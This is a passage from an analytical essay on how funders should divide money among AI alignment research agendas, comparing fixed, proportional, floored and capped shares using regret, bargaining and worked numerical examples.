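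Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that dividing the same money and time differently could raise scientific output by about 160%. They treat this figure as a plausible upper bound, since the method relies on hypothetical choices and on researchers' beliefs about themselves.

If agendas varied as much as researchers in a narrow field do, with a lognormal distribution and square-root returns, an equal split among many agendas would lose about 58% of what a funder with perfect knowledge could achieve. But an agenda employs many people, and their differences tend to average out. If each agenda had 100 researchers drawn at random from that distribution, an equal split would lose only about 2%.

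Large gaps between agendas must therefore come from something that all the researchers on an agenda share, such as an assumption about future AI systems. Such gaps seem likely, because talented people can achieve little if the central assumption of their work is false. So in hindsight, a 10 to 1 ratio between the values of two agendas is probably more realistic than 5 to 4. But the funder has to choose beforehand, when the gap in expected value may be much smaller. In the hedging case, A is five times as good as B in world G and useless in world H, but on the funder's best guess the ratio of their expected values is only 5 to 4.

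### Shares in proportion to credence

A funder could also give each agenda a share equal to the probability that it is the right one. Garrabrant's essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022) defends this kind of proportional betting without assuming that bets are repeated many times. In one essay, *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, a person with $100 can bet at even odds on a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. Garrabrant treats the $100 as belonging to two possible future selves, with $60 owned by the one who will see heads and $40 by the one who will see tails. Each bets all their money on the outcome they will see. The bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

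One advantage of proportional shares is that total spending on each agenda stays the same whether grantmakers act separately or pool their money and average their beliefs. Suppose exactly one of two agendas will work, and two grantmakers have $100 million each. One gives the first agenda a 60% chance and the other gives it 10%, so separately they spend $60 million and $10 million on it, or $70 million in total. If they merge, they give it a 35% chance and spend 35% of $200 million on it, which is again $70 million. If they instead funded only the agenda they thought more likely to work, the first agenda would get $100 million before the merger and nothing after it.

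The defence works only under demanding conditions. Garrabrant's simple case assumes that people can take either side of any bet at a fair price. If a winning dollar earned only 95 cents, betting on both sides would waste money, and the two possible selves would do better to agree on a smaller bet on heads alone.

Such shares are also best only if exactly one agenda does any good in each world. In the two-agenda example, A is the better agenda in world G and B is better in world H, so at q = 0.5 proportional shares give each agenda half in both cases. But in the correlated case, both agendas do most of their good in world G. A funder with logarithmic values would then give A nothing, and the credence-weighted split loses the 18% shown in the table.

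Garrabrant acknowledges that staking the whole $100 on heads would maximise expected value, but sees it as taking money from the self who sees tails. Possible worlds may not have such claims on an alignment budget. People alive today do not know whether they live in G or H, and presumably want the lowest overall chance of catastrophe. At q = 0.5, that means backing A alone.

*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, an EA Forum post that simulates a risk-averse donor, offers a more modest defence. It compares three ways of dividing money: giving everything to the cause with the highest estimated value, using the minimax split, and giving each cause a share proportional to its estimated value. Proportional shares were rarely the best option but "never extremely wrong", and on average they came closest to the ideal allocation. In the two-agenda example, they would give A 56%.

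The simulation measured how far the shares were from the ideal ones, which is a poor guide to how much good they lose. With square-root returns and productivities of 5 and 4, an equal split is 11 percentage points from the best share for A but loses almost nothing. A commenter on the post also objected to the risk aversion behind it. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or toss a coin to choose which one to help for certain. A sufficiently risk-averse donor picks the coin toss, although each person would prefer a 60% chance of help to a 50% chance.

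### Constant shares of computing power

The most detailed test of fixed shares in AI safety concerns computing power. Gan models a regulator who tells one laboratory how to divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Without intervention, the laboratory uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and after 18 months it reaches AI that outperforms top experts. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The regulator may delay progress by up to 12 months. It may also reduce customers' total service by up to a set amount, which in the main case equals 11.5% of what they would have received during the original 18 months.

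The regulator has to choose constant shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible "technologies". They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing computing power, whether it also advances capabilities, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. Gan evaluates 11,804 constant splits under all 13 technologies and chooses the one with the lowest maximum regret, measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

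In the main case, if customers can use all the computing power that capability research later frees, the chosen split gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. In the ten technologies where safety work does not also advance capabilities, choosing the split in advance causes very little regret, at most 0.28 points across all the budgets and assumptions about customers in the main analysis. When safety work can also advance capabilities, the largest regret is between 4.8 and 8.4 points.

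If safety research also speeds up capability research (a spillover), customers lose less from a given split, and a regulator who knew this could allocate more to safety research. In the main case, finding out whether spillovers exist would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not change it.

The small regrets are less reassuring than they look, because Gan compares each constant split only with other constant splits. When the regulator knows the baseline technology, the best constant split leaves a 57.7% risk of catastrophe, while a plan that spends more on safety early leaves 51.0%. Unless safety work also advances capabilities, keeping the share constant therefore adds far more risk than not knowing the technology. Regret also shrinks when every option is bad. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the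 baseline, the chosen split leaves a 96.8% risk, compared with 97.9% for doing nothing, so no choice of shares could make much difference.

Gan divides computing power among uses, not among alignment agendas, and the result probably does not apply to agendas. Doubt about how productive safety research is affects how much good a given split does, but barely changes which feasible split is best. Doubt about agendas is often about which one is better. Halving the payoffs of both A and B would not change an expected-value funder's choice, but lowering q from 0.5 to 0.4 in the hedging case would reverse it.

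### Bargaining between worldviews

Other defences of fixed shares do not depend on statistics. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a newer page with the same title as Karnofsky's essay, argues that some worldviews cannot be compared on a common scale because they differ about what is good. Coefficient therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this does not maximise impact by any single standard, and says it has no precise formula.

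This argument is much weaker for alignment agendas. The supporters of interpretability, control and theory mostly want the same thing, a lower risk of catastrophe, and disagree about how to get it. The same reduction in risk is worth as much whichever agenda achieves it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that with perfect information a funder might put all its resources behind one worldview.

Grantmakers who still cannot agree on one probability for world G could bargain instead. Suppose one adviser is sure that the world is G and another is sure that it is H. Under Nash bargaining, a standard model of fair agreement, they would choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If no deal means no funding, that product in the hedging case is (2 + 8x)(6 − 6x), which is largest when A gets 37.5%. In the correlated case, A gets nothing. These are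 the same shares as under the logarithmic rule, because maximising a product also maximises the sum of the logarithms.

The answer changes if each adviser already controls half the budget. Without a deal, they would split it equally, and any move away from that split would help one and hurt the other. Equal shares are then a stable agreement in both cases, but only because each adviser started with half, and the funder cannot use bargaining to decide what those starting shares should be.

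Lending between teams can improve on rigid shares when the teams disagree about the future. Suppose one team thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, after which safety money is useless, and another thinks the chance is 20%. The second team lends the first $10 million, and the first agrees to repay $20 million if transformative AI has not arrived by then. By its own estimate, the first team gains $10 million for an expected repayment of $4 million, while the second gives up $10 million for an expected $16 million. Both expect to benefit, provided that somebody can enforce the repayment. A single funder could do so, but if the teams belong to separate organisations, the borrower might run out of money or decide that some other emergency is more important.

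### Lobbying, fashion and predictability

A fixed share limits how much an agenda can gain by persuading the funder that it is promising. If the share for interpretability is 30%, a team that exaggerates its prospects can take money from other interpretability teams but not from control research. Fixed shares also protect unfashionable work, whereas an expected-value funder in the hedging case would move the whole budget each time opinion about q crossed 3/7, even if nobody had learned much.

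Researchers also need to know whether they will have jobs. If output grows with the square root of funding, an agenda that receives 20% of a budget one year and 80% the next produces about 5% less over the two years than one that receives 50% in both. The loss could be greater, since people who leave may not come back. However, a fixed share gives up some output if the swings would have followed real changes in what the agenda could achieve.

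Fixed shares also redirect some of the lobbying, since advocates can press for a larger percentage before the funder sets it, or relabel their work to fit the category with the most unspent money. Garrabrant similarly suggests in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* that much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw boundaries. A funder with fixed shares for agendas would have to decide, for example, whether a project that uses probes to monitor a hostile model counts as interpretability or control.

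### Inconsistent exchange rates

The best-known objection to fixed budgets is that they can waste opportunities in a way every side would regret. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, imagines a funder who gives a constant amount each year to two causes, green and red. The following numbers illustrate the argument.

In the first year, the last grant in the red budget produces 3 units of red good, though the same money could have produced 5 units of green. By making that grant, the funder treats a green unit as worth at most 0.6 of a red one. In the second year, green grants produce less and red grants produce more. The last green grant produces 4 units, while the same money could have produced 4 units of red, so the funder now treats a green unit as worth at least as much as a red one.

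The two exchange rates are inconsistent, and the funder could have done better by both standards. Moving the red grant's money to green in the first year loses 3 red units and gains 5 green. Moving the green grant's money to red in the second year loses 4 green units and gains 4 red. Making both moves leaves the funder with one more unit of each over the two years.

Trades between budgets would fix this, and Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed for them. Sempere considers such trades a patch, because the exchange rates would depend on which side negotiates better. He would rather the funder estimate how much it values progress in each cause and equalise marginal values across causes and years. He admits that estimates for speculative work on the long-term future are still very rudimentary, but thinks better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of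 billions.

Defenders of separate budgets have two good replies. A cause that could save money in a bad year and spend it in a good one would avoid much of the waste without trading with other causes. Separate budgets also protect each cause from the mistakes of the others. If AI safety advocates became more alarmed every year and kept borrowing from the animal welfare budget, they might never repay it.

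The objection is harder to answer for shares divided between alignment agendas, because the value of each agenda is measured in the same unit, risk removed. With square-root returns and productivities of 5 and 4, an equal split leaves the next dollar 1.25 times as effective in the first agenda as in the second. A funder who keeps that split is acting as though a point of risk removed by the second agenda were worth 1.25 points removed by the first. With productivities of 10 and 1, the implied rate is ten to one, which no moral view supports. The remaining defence is that a funder who cannot estimate the productivities cannot find the better split.

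### Outliers, stale percentages and the counting of agendas

Rigid shares are worst at handling exceptional opportunities. Coefficient's $160 million commitment to Resolution equalled about 46% of all it committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. A funder that had reserved 20% of that year's money for such work could have offered less than half as much. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the investor Charlie Munger as saying of his own company's record that "almost all huge errors were in not making a purchase."

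A funder can allow exceptions, as Open Philanthropy planned to do for outliers. But applicants will then compete to look exceptional, which brings back some of the lobbying that fixed shares were meant to limit.

Fixed percentages also go out of date, and this does more harm when they are finely tuned to current estimates. Suppose returns grow with the square root of funding and one agenda is 10 times as productive as the other. The best split gives the stronger agenda 99% of the budget. If the ranking later reverses and the percentages stay the same, the funder loses 80% of the value that the new best split would produce. An equal split loses 23% both before and after the reversal. A funder who intends to leave the shares alone for years should therefore keep them closer to equal than current estimates suggest.

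A weakness of equal shares is that they depend on how the funder counts agendas. An equal split among the seven techniques that Dung and Mai examined would give a combined 43% to RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, which share five failure modes. If the funder counted those three as one agenda, they would get 20% between them. Proportional shares avoid this problem only if the probability assigned to a merged agenda equals the sum of the probabilities assigned to its parts, which it does not when several parts could work at once. The funder could instead divide money first among groups with different failure modes and then within each group, as governments grouped vaccine candidates by platform.

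### Floors, caps and scheduled revision

A funder can get some of the benefits of fixed shares by guaranteeing each agenda a minimum, or floor, and letting the rest of the money move. The next table compares an equal split against a 20% floor for both A and B, and gives the loss in points by each rule's own measure.

| Rule | 50/50, hedging case | 20% floor, hedging case | 50/50, correlated case | 20% floor, correlated case |
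|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean–variance, λ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 1.26 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.37 |
| Maxmin | 0.39 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Expected logarithm | 0.09 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

If the funder's estimates are right, the floor never loses more than the equal split. In the hedging case it loses nothing under four of the five rules, because they already give each agenda at least 20%. With square-root returns and productivities of 10 and 1, the floor loses 7% of the best achievable return, compared with 23% for an equal split. If the funder has the ranking backwards, the loss is 47% with the floor and 80% without it.

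Floors suit a funder who wants to maintain some expertise in every agenda, but they add up quickly. A 5% floor for each of 18 research directions would commit 90% of the budget. Open Philanthropy's 10% for straightforward charity worked as a floor, because Open Philanthropy planned to top up that category only if its other reasoning allocated less than 10%. Advance commitments can work the same way. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, so recipients could plan around that figure, and it later increased the amount.

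Caps address a different problem, which is that the people who run a project often know more about it than the funder and want it to grow. Hu and colleagues model a company whose managers enjoy running large projects. Headquarters knows the range of possible returns but has no probabilities for them, and wants to minimise its largest regret. If it cannot pay managers to hold back, the best policy is to let them spend as much as they like up to a cap, which is a fixed fraction of the available budget:

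α/(α + β),

where α is the highest possible profit per dollar and β is the most the company could lose per dollar when a manager overspends. If the best possible project returns $3 for every dollar, α is 2. If managers would spend money even on a worthless project, β is 1 and the cap is 67%. If their bias is weaker and β is 0.5, the cap rises to 80%.

The formula sets a higher cap for projects with more potential, which makes sense for speculative research. The advantage of a cap over a rigid share depends on how biased the manager is. A manager with the weaker bias will leave the money unspent if the project is worthless, so the largest regret under a cap is 40% of the budget, compared with 67% under the best rigid share. A manager with the stronger bias may spend up to the cap whatever the project is worth, so the largest regret is 67% under either rule. An alignment funder should therefore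 prefer caps for teams it trusts to return money they cannot use well.

Hard caps can also block good work. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that managers who exhaust their budgets stop spending until the next reset, even if good opportunities arise. In some cases the company can safely raise the cap by paying managers who invest little. With α and β both equal to 1, the best payment scheme raises the cap from 50% to about 65%. A research funder might do something similar by letting a team keep part of its unspent grant for general use.

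Scheduled revision keeps a share fixed for a period and changes it at a date or milestone the funder has announced. Gan's model suggests that even one planned change can be valuable. In the main case with known technology, the best rule with a single change gives safety 25.8% of computing power until the AI is 30% of the way to its final capability, and 5% afterwards. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 57.7% to 52.1%. A plan that can change the shares at each of twelve stages lowers the risk to 51.0%, so the single change achieves about five-sixths of that reduction.

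Revising shares as work proceeds can help too. *PrimeScientist* (2026) tests an AI system that divides its research effort among competing plans. The system averaged a score of 0.537 when it adjusted the balance between exploring plans and concentrating on promising ones to suit its remaining budget. It averaged 0.502 when every plan had an equal chance, 0.452 with a fixed moderate concentration on promising plans, and 0.507 with a fixed strong concentration. The adaptive policy led on only three of the six tasks, so the evidence for it is modest. The system could also score its results as it worked, which alignment funders mostly cannot do.

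Without such scores, frequent revision could bring back the swings in funding that fixed shares prevent. A funder could set shares for two or three years, state in advance which findings would change them, and keep some money outside the shares for exceptional grants. If transformative AI might arrive within that time, the funder would have to review the shares sooner.
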